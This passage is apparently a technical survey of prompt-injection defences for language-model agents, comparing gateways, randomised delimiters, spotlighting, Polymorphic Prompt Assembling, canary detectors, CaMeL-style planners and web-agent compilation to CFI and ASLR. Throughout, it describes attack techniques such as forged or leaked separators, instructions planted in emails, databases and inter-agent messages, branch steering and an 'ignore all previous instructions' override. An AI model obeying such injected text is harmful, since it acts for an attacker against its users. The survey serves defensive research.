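The gateway keeps a request as a series of segments, each with its text, role, priority, source and other metadata. System instructions (S) have the highest priority, followed by the developer's template (D), the user's message (U) and retrieved documents (R):

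S > D > U > R

It then carries out three checks:

1. It searches the user's message and retrieved documents for suspicious phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and computes a risk score. This check alone cannot block a request.
2. It looks for text in those segments that imitates the markers of a more privileged role. It can remove the markers and let the rest through.
3. It compares the same segments with a list of forbidden phrases, and blocks the request if it finds one while a higher-priority segment is present.

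The third check blocks a request if a forbidden pattern occurs in a U or R segment and the request also contains an S or D segment. Nearly every application has a system prompt or a developer's template, so the second condition is almost always true and the rule amounts to searching untrusted text for forbidden phrases. The gateway uses the source labels to decide where to search, but the rule does not use the ranking of users above documents.

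Alam and colleagues tested PCFI on 150 requests they had assembled themselves, 50 harmless and 100 containing attacks. The gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the harmless requests, with a median delay of 0.04 milliseconds. Even if the harmless requests were a fair sample of real ones, zero false alarms in 50 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. A larger problem is that the attacks were of the type the rules target. The paper's example attack tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, which is almost identical to one of the forbidden phrases. The researchers acknowledge that rewording an injection may get it past the rules. The gateway would also block a harmless article about prompt injection that quoted one of the phrases. The researchers counted requests stopped at the gateway and did not measure whether any model would have obeyed the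 attacks.

Alam and colleagues describe the connection to CFI as "inspiration rather than as a direct theoretical transfer". PCFI has no graph of permitted steps and no counterpart to the check before each jump. It examines the text once, before the model generates any tokens. If a reworded injection passes, PCFI does not limit what the model writes next or which tools it calls. This is like scanning a compiled program's input for known machine code and then running the program with no checks on its jumps.

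## Randomising the layout of the prompt

StruQ's front-end can keep delimiters out of untrusted text because it reserves special tokens for them. Developers who use a model through a company's API usually can't reserve tokens or retrain the model, so they have to mark boundaries with ordinary text, which an attacker can also type. Several defences therefore randomise the boundary, much as ASLR randomises memory addresses. The prompt still has to specify the boundary, so the secret is always part of the model's input.

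### Random strings around untrusted text

The simplest version is random-sequence enclosure. The software generates a random string, puts a copy before and after the untrusted text, and adds an instruction to treat everything between the two copies as data. Schulhoff, who founded the website Learn Prompting, cites a 2022 post by Armstrong and Gorman in an early description of the technique. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* advises developers to take the string from a secure random source, make it too long to guess, and use a new one for every model call.

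The attacker is assumed to need the random string to close the enclosure early and add text that appears to come from the developer. Guessing it is impractical because ten random letters and digits have about 52 bits of entropy, more than ASLR provides on any current desktop system.

But an attacker may not need to guess correctly, because a language model, unlike the Perl interpreter that Kc and colleagues modified, doesn't require an exact match. In *FATH*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a defence that isolates untrusted text between marked boundaries. Their simulated attacker imitated the boundaries with new random strings, and the attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time on GPT-3.5, depending on the injected task.

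### Spotlighting

In 2024, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft extended the idea in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, which describes three ways to make the source of a text more obvious to a model. Delimiting puts markers at the start and end of the text. Datamarking repeats a marker throughout, for instance in place of every space, so that even a sentence in the middle of a long document is marked. Encoding converts the whole text into a format such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model has to decode it.

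They tested these methods on OpenAI models from 2023, using 1,000 synthetic documents that each told the model to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved an attack success rate of about 60%. Datamarking reduced the rate from around 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised a document, and to 8% when it answered questions about one. Encoding reduced the rates to 0% and 1.8%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often made mistakes decoding the text, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for more capable models such as GPT-4. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues later agreed that Base64 was among the most effective defences but made models worse at some tasks, and they proposed combining several encodings.

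None of this requires randomness, but Hines and colleagues added it because they assumed that an attacker would eventually see the whole system prompt. Before each model call, the software can draw a new marker of *k* characters from a set of *N*, which gives the attacker a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it. Five characters from a set of 30 allow about 24 million markers, or 24.5 bits. If the marker only replaces spaces, an attacker can avoid it by writing without them, so the software can also insert the marker at random positions. Hines and colleagues reported no separate measurements for these random versions.

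An attacker gains less from knowing the datamarking marker than from knowing a closing delimiter, because the software adds the marker to whatever the attacker writes. The defence depends more on whether the model heeds the marker. Hines and colleagues acknowledged this limit by comparing spotlighting to the telephone network's control tones, which callers wouldn't trigger by accident but could imitate on purpose. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting on simulated agent tasks and found an attack success rate as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks but above 95% for adaptive ones.

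### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) proposed Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), whose reasoning is closer to that of ASLR. For each request, the software picks a pair of separators at random from a prepared list, puts the user's input between them and names them in the system prompt. It can also pick the wording of the system prompt at random. The attacker may know the whole list but not which pair the software has picked for this request.

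If the list has *n* pairs, the probability that an attack succeeds is

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

The first term is the chance of guessing the right pair, in which case the attack is assumed to succeed. In the second term, *q* is the chance that the attack works despite a wrong guess. For ASLR, *q* is close to zero, because a jump to the wrong address rarely does anything useful. For PPA, the second term is the larger part of the risk. The final list had 84 pairs with an average *q* of up to 5%, which makes P about 6.1%. Correct guesses account for only 1.2 percentage points of that, and P would still be 5% with a list of unlimited length.

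Wang and colleagues therefore put most of their effort into reducing *q*. They wrote 100 separators, tested them against 20 strong attacks, kept the best 20, and had a language model produce variations over several rounds. Long separators made of repeated symbols and explicit words such as "BEGIN" worked best, while emoji never brought *q* below 10%. Some separators mark the boundary for the model more effectively than others, whether or not the attacker knows them, whereas one random address hides a function as well as another.

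The system prompt's wording mattered even more. With the same list of separators, attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst, even though the choice of separator was equally well hidden in both cases.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues used the best separators and wording. They ran each of 1,200 attacks from 12 known categories five times on four models. The models' task was always to summarise the user's text.

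| Model | Attacks stopped | Most successful category of attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | Pretending the task is already finished (4.8%) |
| GPT-4 | 98.1% | Pretending the task is already finished (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7% | Asking the model to play a role (10.0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.8% | Asking the model to play a role (33.4%) |

The paper reports a defence rate above 98% "across models" for PPA, but only the two OpenAI models reached that figure. PPA took 0.06 milliseconds per request, compared with 30 to 500 milliseconds for defences that run a second model to inspect the input. It's hard to tell how much the randomness contributed, because the evaluation didn't include a version of PPA that always used the same good separator. The attacks were also variations on published ones, and knowing the correct separator would have helped few of them.

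### A new separator for every request

PPA's fixed list has another weakness. Its separators are public, and if a model repeats one in a reply, an attacker can put it in later requests and wait for the software to pick it again. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list with separators that the software generates for each request. The software combines the time, a session identifier and a fresh random number, hashes them with SHA-256, and uses 96 bits of the result in each marker. The opening and closing markers differ. An attacker would need the separator for the current request, because one leaked from an earlier request would not work.

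Dorzhiev and Liu compared the two versions on Llama 3.3 70B. One payload, which combined obfuscated spelling with false urgency, succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against the generated separators. On a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 45 and 38, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A different payload imitated boundary markers to make the model reveal the real ones. The model leaked a separator in 46.7% of 30 attempts with the fixed list, and in none with generated separators. The injected task failed every time in both versions, so the result only measures leakage. Zero leaks in 30 attempts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 10%.

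The fall from 88 to 38 is more likely due to the new markers' appearance than to their secrecy. The payload was a fixed text that made no use of a leaked separator, and no separator leaked in those runs. A longer secret can't hinder an attacker who isn't trying to guess it. The model may treat the new markers as boundaries more reliably because they look different, which would fit what Wang and colleagues found about the form of separators. A test with one generated separator held constant would have settled the question.

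The paper reports that the extra work adds 2.7 microseconds, though its own averages imply 2.7 milliseconds. Either is small compared with the half-second or more that a model typically takes to reply.

### What the secret protects

An attacker who wants to reuse a program's code under ASLR has to supply the right address, but text injected into a prompt doesn't need one. Willison (2023) showed this in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* by giving ChatGPT text to summarise that contained an instruction but no delimiters. The model followed the instruction. He noted that random delimiters would be harder to forge, but this attack didn't use forged delimiters.

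A secret separator therefore protects against text made to look as if it is outside the data, but not against text that stays inside the data and still gets the model to follow its instructions. In PPA's formula, *q* covers both this second kind of attack and imitations that are good enough to work.

In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) found that many models disclosed a confidential system prompt when the request looked like a routine formatting job, even though they refused direct requests. They argue that randomised structure cannot prevent this, because the confidential text remains in the context window and the model treats the request as a legitimate transformation of it. They didn't test PPA, but nothing in its design would change what the model will reformat.

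Randomisation works much more like ASLR when ordinary software has to look up the randomised value. Browser agents often receive a web page as a list of buttons and links, each with an ID, and click one by sending its ID back to the browser. If the IDs are sequential numbers, an attacker can add text to the page that describes a harmless button but gives it the ID of a real, harmful one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, replaced these numbers with random six-character IDs, as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser does. With numbered IDs, the attack succeeded 33% to 100% of the time across six models. With random IDs, it never succeeded if the attacker made no guess or a wrong one, but it succeeded 60% to 100% of the time if the attacker had the correct ID.

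ASLR produces the same pattern for a similar reason. The attacker needs the exact ID of one particular button on the real page, and a near match won't work in the browser. If the IDs use lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possible IDs, or 31 bits.

Choi and colleagues also added a random suffix to the field names in structured data, such as "sender" in an email record, and told the model to trust only fields with the suffix. The success rate of attacks that forged a field fell from between 31% and 43% to at most 3%. It stayed at or below 3% even when the attacker had the correct suffix, so secrecy can't explain the improvement. The added instruction or the unusual format may explain most of it.

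In a complete agent running GPT-5.2, random field names reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the remaining attacks added a false entry to a list, such as an extra payment in a bank statement, and the agent included it in the total. The entry's wrong suffix made no difference because the agent never looked up a field by its exact name.

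### Failed attempts and leaks

A wrong guess against ASLR usually causes a crash that somebody can notice. A failed injection usually ends in a normal reply, so the user gets the summary they asked for, the software records a successful request, and the attacker can try again with another document.

This makes small success rates less reassuring. The average attack success rate against PPA on GPT-3.5 was 1.83%. If every attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 38 attempts, compared with about 45,000 against a 16-bit address that the system redraws each time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some injections work far more often than others, and an attacker who can find out which ones work has an advantage. Wang and colleagues note that attackers can experiment with an agent and watch how it responds. This is easy with a public chatbot,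 but harder when the attacker emails a stranger and never sees the agent's reply.

A developer can penalise failed attacks, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious requests. But the software then has to recognise a failed injection, which is nearly as hard as recognising a successful one. With ASLR, the processor detects the failure by raising a fault on a bad address, which requires no judgement about intent.

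Changing the secret separator helps because, as with stack canaries, it prevents an attacker from building up knowledge across attempts. Randomising prompts is better than randomising code layout in this respect, because a prompt can use a new separator for every model call with little overhead, whereas programs rarely change their layout while running.

A randomised prompt layout is harder to keep secret than a randomised code layout. To learn an address, an attacker normally needs a bug that reveals memory or a way to infer the layout. A model generates text from everything in its context window, including the separator, so it can reveal the separator while working as designed. When Dorzhiev and Liu explicitly asked the model in a test input to repeat the boundary markers, it did so in all 30 attempts, with both the fixed list and generated separators. A leaked separator is harmless if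 the software has already discarded it, but an attacker can exploit it if it stays in use for the rest of a conversation, which is a good reason to follow Salesforce's advice and change it for each model call.

Dorzhiev and Liu suggest a filter that removes anything resembling a separator from the model's replies. They also recommend adding a secret key to the hash, because without one, anyone who can read the time, the session identifier and the random number in a log can recompute the separator. Neither measure changes how the model responds to an instruction that doesn't involve the separators.

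### Secrets that detect an injection

A secret can also serve as a canary. In known-answer detection, the software gives a separate model, the detector, a random key and the untrusted text, and asks it to repeat the key and ignore the text. If the reply lacks the key, the software assumes that the text diverted the detector and flags it as an injection:

flag the text if the key is not in detector(instruction + text)

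The key must be secret because an attacker who knew it could tell the detector to output it. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this method the most effective of the detectors it compared, but some injections passed the check because they left the detector's instruction intact.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) improved the method by training the detector to be easier to hijack, since a detector that readily follows injected instructions will fail to repeat the key more often. The training alternates between searching for injected text that leaves the key in the detector's reply but still diverts the main model, and adjusting the detector to catch that text while still repeating the key for clean text. Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew everything about both models and the detection instruction except the seven-character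 key. Across seven kinds of task, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections of any kind in their main tests. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of optimised injections and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean text for some tasks.

DataSentinel detects a change of task, and it was less effective when the attacker wanted the same task with a different answer, such as getting a spam filter to pass a spam message. Stack canaries have blind spots too, but an ordinary overflow has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address, whereas injected text can reach the main model without disturbing the detector. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) found a structural weakness in known-answer detection, and Nasr and colleagues got past DataSentinel in every case they tried.

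FATH, the 2024 system whose tests included the imitated boundaries, uses secrets to authenticate the model's output. For each query, the software generates five random tags. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text. The model should use the other three to separate its reasoning, its answer to the user, and any response to instructions found in the outside text. Ordinary software then keeps only what is inside the tag for the user's answer. The model therefore doesn't have to ignore an injected instruction, as long as it puts its response to that instruction in the right tag.

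FATH assumes that the attacker doesn't know the tags, and the software checks them exactly, but the model writes them. An attacker can therefore inject an instruction to put the response under the authorised tag without knowing what that tag is. In the main tests, adaptive attacks of this kind never succeeded on GPT-3.5 but succeeded 26% to 34% of the time on Llama 3 8B. FATH also lowered the average quality score of ordinary answers, from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama 3.

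Wang, Wu and colleagues also removed parts of FATH to see which ones mattered. The random tags and the instructions that tell the model to sort its responses both helped, but the instructions helped more. Adaptive attacks on GPT-3.5 succeeded 6% to 18% of the time without the tags and 34% to 56% of the time without the instructions.

Training can supply some of that willingness without a secret. *LTBD* (2026) gives a model delimiters with specially trained embeddings and assumes the attacker knows all of them. Forged copies gave the attacker almost no advantage over a plain injection, although the training had included all five forgery patterns used in the test.

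## Fixing an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text

StruQ, spotlighting and Polymorphic Prompt Assembling all let the same model read the attacker's text and choose the agent's next action. Another family of defences separates these two tasks. A planner, which sees only the user's request, writes out the steps in advance, and conventional software carries them out. A quarantined model reads any untrusted text that the steps retrieve, but it cannot add or change a step. This is the closest published counterpart of CFI for agents, because the permitted paths are fixed before the attacker's text arrives.

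### Two models and a controller

The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a quarantined model, which has no tools and which an attacker might take over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes messages between the two models.

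Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as $VAR2, and sends the privileged model only a notice that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary, so it cannot act on that instruction.

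Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. It has to replace free text with a variable name, because a hijacked model could put a new injection in the text.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't help a user who pastes an attacker's text into their own request, since the privileged model treats everything in the user's request as trusted.

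### One request through CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues pointed out a further gap in the pattern and introduced a system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes their example, in which a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

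CaMeL's planner responds by writing a program in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, the program for this request looks like this:

```
notes   = find_meeting_notes()
name    = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

The planner writes all five lines of the program before any component reads the notes, and an interpreter then runs them. Whatever the notes contain, the agent will query the quarantined model twice, fetch one document and send one email. If someone has added a sentence to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's calendar, the agent won't delete it, because no line deletes anything and the quarantined model has no tools.

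The notes still supply the name and the address. Someone who can edit them can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the agent will then send the document to a stranger while following its plan exactly. They could also change which document the agent sends. The planner can require an answer in a particular format, such as an email address. This keeps the quarantined model from returning a paragraph of text, but the attacker's address also fits the format.

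CaMeL's capabilities address this gap. A capability is a tag that records where a value came from and who may read it. The interpreter attaches one to every value and carries it over to anything computed from that value. The notes are untrusted, so the name and address taken from them are untrusted as well. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the capabilities of the call's arguments and determines whether the call is allowed.

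A policy for sending email might require the recipient to be someone the user already trusts or someone with permission to read the attachment. If the notes contain Bob's real address and he has access to the document, the email goes out. If they contain a stranger's address, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the user to approve it. If altered notes made the agent send Bob the wrong document, this policy would not block the email as long as Bob was allowed to read that document.

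### CFI's assumptions outside the model

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapt the definition of CFI to agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. An agent has CFI if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may decide which branch of the program runs but cannot add a new one. They conclude that a single CaMeL agent meets this definition.

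CaMeL recreates, in ordinary software, the conditions that a language model cannot provide internally. CFI requires non-writable code. In CaMeL the code is the plan, which is held by the interpreter and can't be edited by the tools or the quarantined model. An email also can't compete with the plan the way it can with a developer's instructions in a context window, because an interpreter determines what CaMeL does next and doesn't treat the text of emails as instructions.

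CFI also requires non-executable data. CaMeL's interpreter stores whatever a tool returns as a value. It can copy that value, compare it with another or pass it to the quarantined model, but it never runs the value as part of the program. The quarantined model still receives instructions and data through the same channel and may well follow an instruction it was supposed to summarise, but it can only produce another value.

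CaMeL has less need for CFI's third condition, unique labels. Labels guard jumps whose destination is computed at run time, but a CaMeL plan names each tool in its own text, so an attacker has no stored destination to change. The interpreter also stores its position in the plan where untrusted data cannot reach it, so there is no exposed return address for a shadow stack to protect.

A plan can restrict an agent more tightly than a control-flow graph restricts a compiled program, because the plan covers only one request. CFI did little to protect the file-sharing client smbclient, whose graph includes paths to every file command. A general-purpose agent has the same problem if its permitted actions include everything its tools can do, but a plan for summarising a web page has no path to the email tool. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined 144 combinations of a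 banking task and an injected task. They judged that 97 of the attacks needed a tool call or file read that should never appear in the plan for the user's task.

The planner can also lose this advantage by writing a plan that lets untrusted text determine the agent's actions. One of the banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs of CaMeL without policies, the planner wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool and called it, so whoever wrote the file chose the actions even though the interpreter kept to the plan.

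The plan is also less reliable than the control-flow graphs used in the original work. Abadi and colleagues derived those graphs from finished programs, whereas an agent's plan comes from a language model predicting which steps a request will need. If the model leaves out a necessary step, the task fails, and if it includes an unnecessary one, an attacker has another step to exploit. CFI guarantees that the agent follows the plan, but it can't guarantee that the plan matches what the user wanted.

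### What must still be trusted

The planner has to know which tools exist, and it usually learns this from their descriptions. If outside developers write those descriptions, untrusted text reaches the planner before it starts writing the plan. In *ACE*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Mallick and colleagues used a malicious app's description to change the plan in an earlier system, IsolateGPT.

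The ACE design plans in two stages. The planner first writes an abstract plan using generic tools invented for the task, such as a "file reader" and an "email sender", without seeing which apps the user has installed. A separate step then matches each generic tool to an installed app. Before anything runs, conventional software checks the completed plan against rules about which information each app may receive. A malicious app description might affect which app carries out a step, but should not be able to add steps. ACE blocked every attack in two standard collections of injections and completed more than 80% of a set of tool-use tasks.

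The interpreter also has to work correctly, and Garby and colleagues found several faults in CaMeL's. It updates a variable's tag only when the program assigns a new value to that variable. Suppose a program changes a variable only if an account balance is low. An unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, but its tag still marks it as public. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into other text made the result count as trusted. Neither fault lets an attacker add a step to the plan, but either could let a value past a policy that should have stopped it.

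When a plan fails because the planner made a programming mistake, CaMeL returns the error to the planner and asks for a corrected program. The planner writes this second program after untrusted data has arrived, so an error message that quoted the data would give an attacker a way to reach the planner. CaMeL therefore censors its error messages. But Garby and colleagues note that a policy blocking a program can itself reveal one bit of secret information, and that an attacker could extract a whole secret if the system kept retrying.

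Their own agent, Randori, avoids this by having the planner test and correct its program in a simulated environment that contains only trustworthy data. Only the finished program runs on real data. They also wrote a new interpreter to replace CaMeL's and proved in Lean that it tracks information correctly, so less of the system has to be taken on trust. Developers must still tag each data source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Some tasks also require a command that lets the planner declare an untrusted value acceptable, and the planner must use it carefully.

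### When one agent gives instructions to another

Larger systems often have a central agent that delegates parts of a task to specialised ones. Each specialised agent treats the central agent's message as its user's request, so its planner trusts that message. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can exploit this trust to defeat CaMeL even when every agent uses it.

They built a system with a central agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of some job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, and their plans did not change. But the central agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the injected instruction as part of the request and added an email to an outside address.

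Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The first contains instructions, which the receiving planner reads and which must not depend on anything a tool has returned. The second contains data, which the planner can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter enforces this separation, and each value keeps its capability when it moves from one agent to another.

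The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that they adapted for several agents. AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with injections planted in the tools' results. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent's data into another's instructions. The injections were not designed to defeat CaMeL, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the averages are little evidence of how the defences would perform against adaptive attacks.

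### How many tasks a fixed plan completes

According to Willison, CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Other researchers' reruns support this claim on security, but they also show that using CaMeL left many tasks unfinished, especially with policies switched on.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Without policies or an attack, it completed 66.7% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5. With policies, both figures fell to 37.5%. With so few tasks, these percentages could easily be off by 20 points or more, but the policies plainly prevented some legitimate work. Someone who asks an agent to pay a bill, for instance, wants it to use an account number from an untrusted document.

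The policies had less effect on the attack success rate. CaMeL resisted every attack in the completed runs with policies and 617 of 622 without them, so fixing the plan alone stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's standard injections. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would be more likely to target the values that a plan takes from untrusted text, and policies matter against those attacks.

Randori completed 75% of runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on, about twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

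*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower figure for CaMeL on the whole of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, and none of 629 attacks against it succeeded. SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, completed 59. Adapting CaMeL to a different test setup may have reduced the number it completed, and the comparison with SecureClaw doesn't show how many tasks an undefended agent would have completed.

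CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared agents with and without CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, with no policies. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Using multi-CaMeL reduced the share for those two by less than one further point. All of these agents needed extra documentation, because a planner that writes code to process a tool's output needs the format of that output before receiving any.

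Completion rates also don't measure the work of writing policies and keeping them up to date, which Willison doubts ordinary users can do well. If the system asks for approval whenever a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, users may start approving everything out of habit.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of the more flexible designs of this kind. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

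| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still affect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any results | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
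| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through variable names | The values of those variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The choice of query, but not the wording of the reply |

Only the last pattern is mainly for injections in the user's own message. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns the customer's message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, so the model writes its answer from the query's results alone.

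Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe plan-then-execute as a form of control-flow integrity, but its strength depends heavily on the tools in the plan. They give the example of a file-organising assistant whose plan allows only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make the model find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. In the safer map-reduce design, a separate model checks each file, for instance to see whether it concerns tax, and conventional code then moves the ones that do. A malicious file can still cause itself to be put in the wrong folder, but it cannot affect the other files.

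Some designs fix the steps without writing the whole plan at once. In the f-secure system, the planner produces one step at a time but never receives untrusted results from earlier steps. *SPA* (2026) points out that f-secure doesn't check every argument of every tool call, so untrusted data can still influence how the agent carries out a step.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

A tool such as `send_email` does the same thing every time, so it is fairly easy to plan with. Computer-use agents instead operate a mouse and keyboard. They normally take a new screenshot after each action and use it to choose the next action, so an attacker's text can reach the model at every step.

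*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL-NOVA, a system whose planner writes the whole program without seeing the screen. To compensate, the planner writes branches for many possible situations. At each stage, the program uses a quarantined vision model to describe the screen, then a quarantined language model to check whether the description matches an expected situation, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The program clicks or types only after the result has selected one of the branches.

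These plans are far longer than those for AgentDojo. The middle column below is for CaMeL on screen tasks without NOVA's planning instructions.

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on screen tasks | CaMeL-NOVA on screen tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of a typical plan consists of fallbacks that don't run, but agents completed many more tasks with them. On a set of 60 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA completed 35 within three attempts, while plain CaMeL completed 11. Many of the fallbacks are routine, such as dismissing a cookie banner or checking whether a browser is already open, so the researchers described them once in the planner's standing instructions.

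The paper reports that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of frontier models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. That figure is based on the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without a defence. CaMeL-NOVA completed 62 of them at least once in five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can recognise the successful one and the task can safely be repeated, which rules out tasks such as booking a flight. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps, which reduced its score on the full benchmark to 37.7%, compared with a published 58.1%.

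For UI-TARS, a small open model, the paper reports an improvement of up to 19% over the undefended agent, but this figure also counts repeated attempts. Of the 339 tasks with automatic grading, CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three, whereas the undefended model completed 60. The defence therefore reduced UI-TARS's single-attempt performance by a relatively small amount.

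The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of model that looked at the screen. Three very different vision models completed between 65% and 68% of the same 60 tasks in five attempts. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 came first with 12, and weaker planners tended to leave out the fallbacks. These planners all date from 2025, so current models might do considerably better. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES, which asks the planner for one step at a time while hiding untrusted values from it, used 29.6 times as many.

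Fixing the plan guarantees less when an agent operates a screen than when it calls named tools, because the planner decides that the agent will click but the quarantined model decides where. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, observe that a click on the same spot may open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. An attacker can also mislead the models whose answers select a branch of the plan, an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

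### Giving websites named operations

Piet and colleagues therefore argue that web agents should use named operations, such as adding a product to a basket, instead of clicks. Most websites don't offer a complete set of these to outside software. In a follow-up, *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), Chow, Zhu and colleagues built such sets by hand for the test websites in the WebArena benchmark. They used the sites' existing programming interfaces and, where those fell short, small scripts that operate the browser.

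The documentation also took work. One shop's interface listed a product's size and colour as optional, but rejected clothing orders that omitted them. An ordinary agent can learn this from the error, but a planner has to know it in advance.

Their agent, Baya, writes a Python program from the user's request and tests it on mock data before running it on the live site. If the program fails on the live site, the planner gets only limited diagnostic information, which keeps the page's text from reaching the planner. The researchers compared Baya with two agents that choose each action after seeing the last result.

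| | Baya | Agent with named operations and a browser | Agent with a browser only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Average time | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |

The completion rates cover 581 tasks, and the attack success rates come from a separate benchmark called WASP. Planning in advance did not reduce the number of completed tasks here, although it had for CaMeL on AgentDojo. An agent that chose its actions one at a time completed fewer tasks, even when it had the named operations. But Baya took nearly four times as long as that agent, and somebody had to prepare each website beforehand. The results don't show how well Baya would work on an unprepared site.

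### When the next step is in the untrusted text

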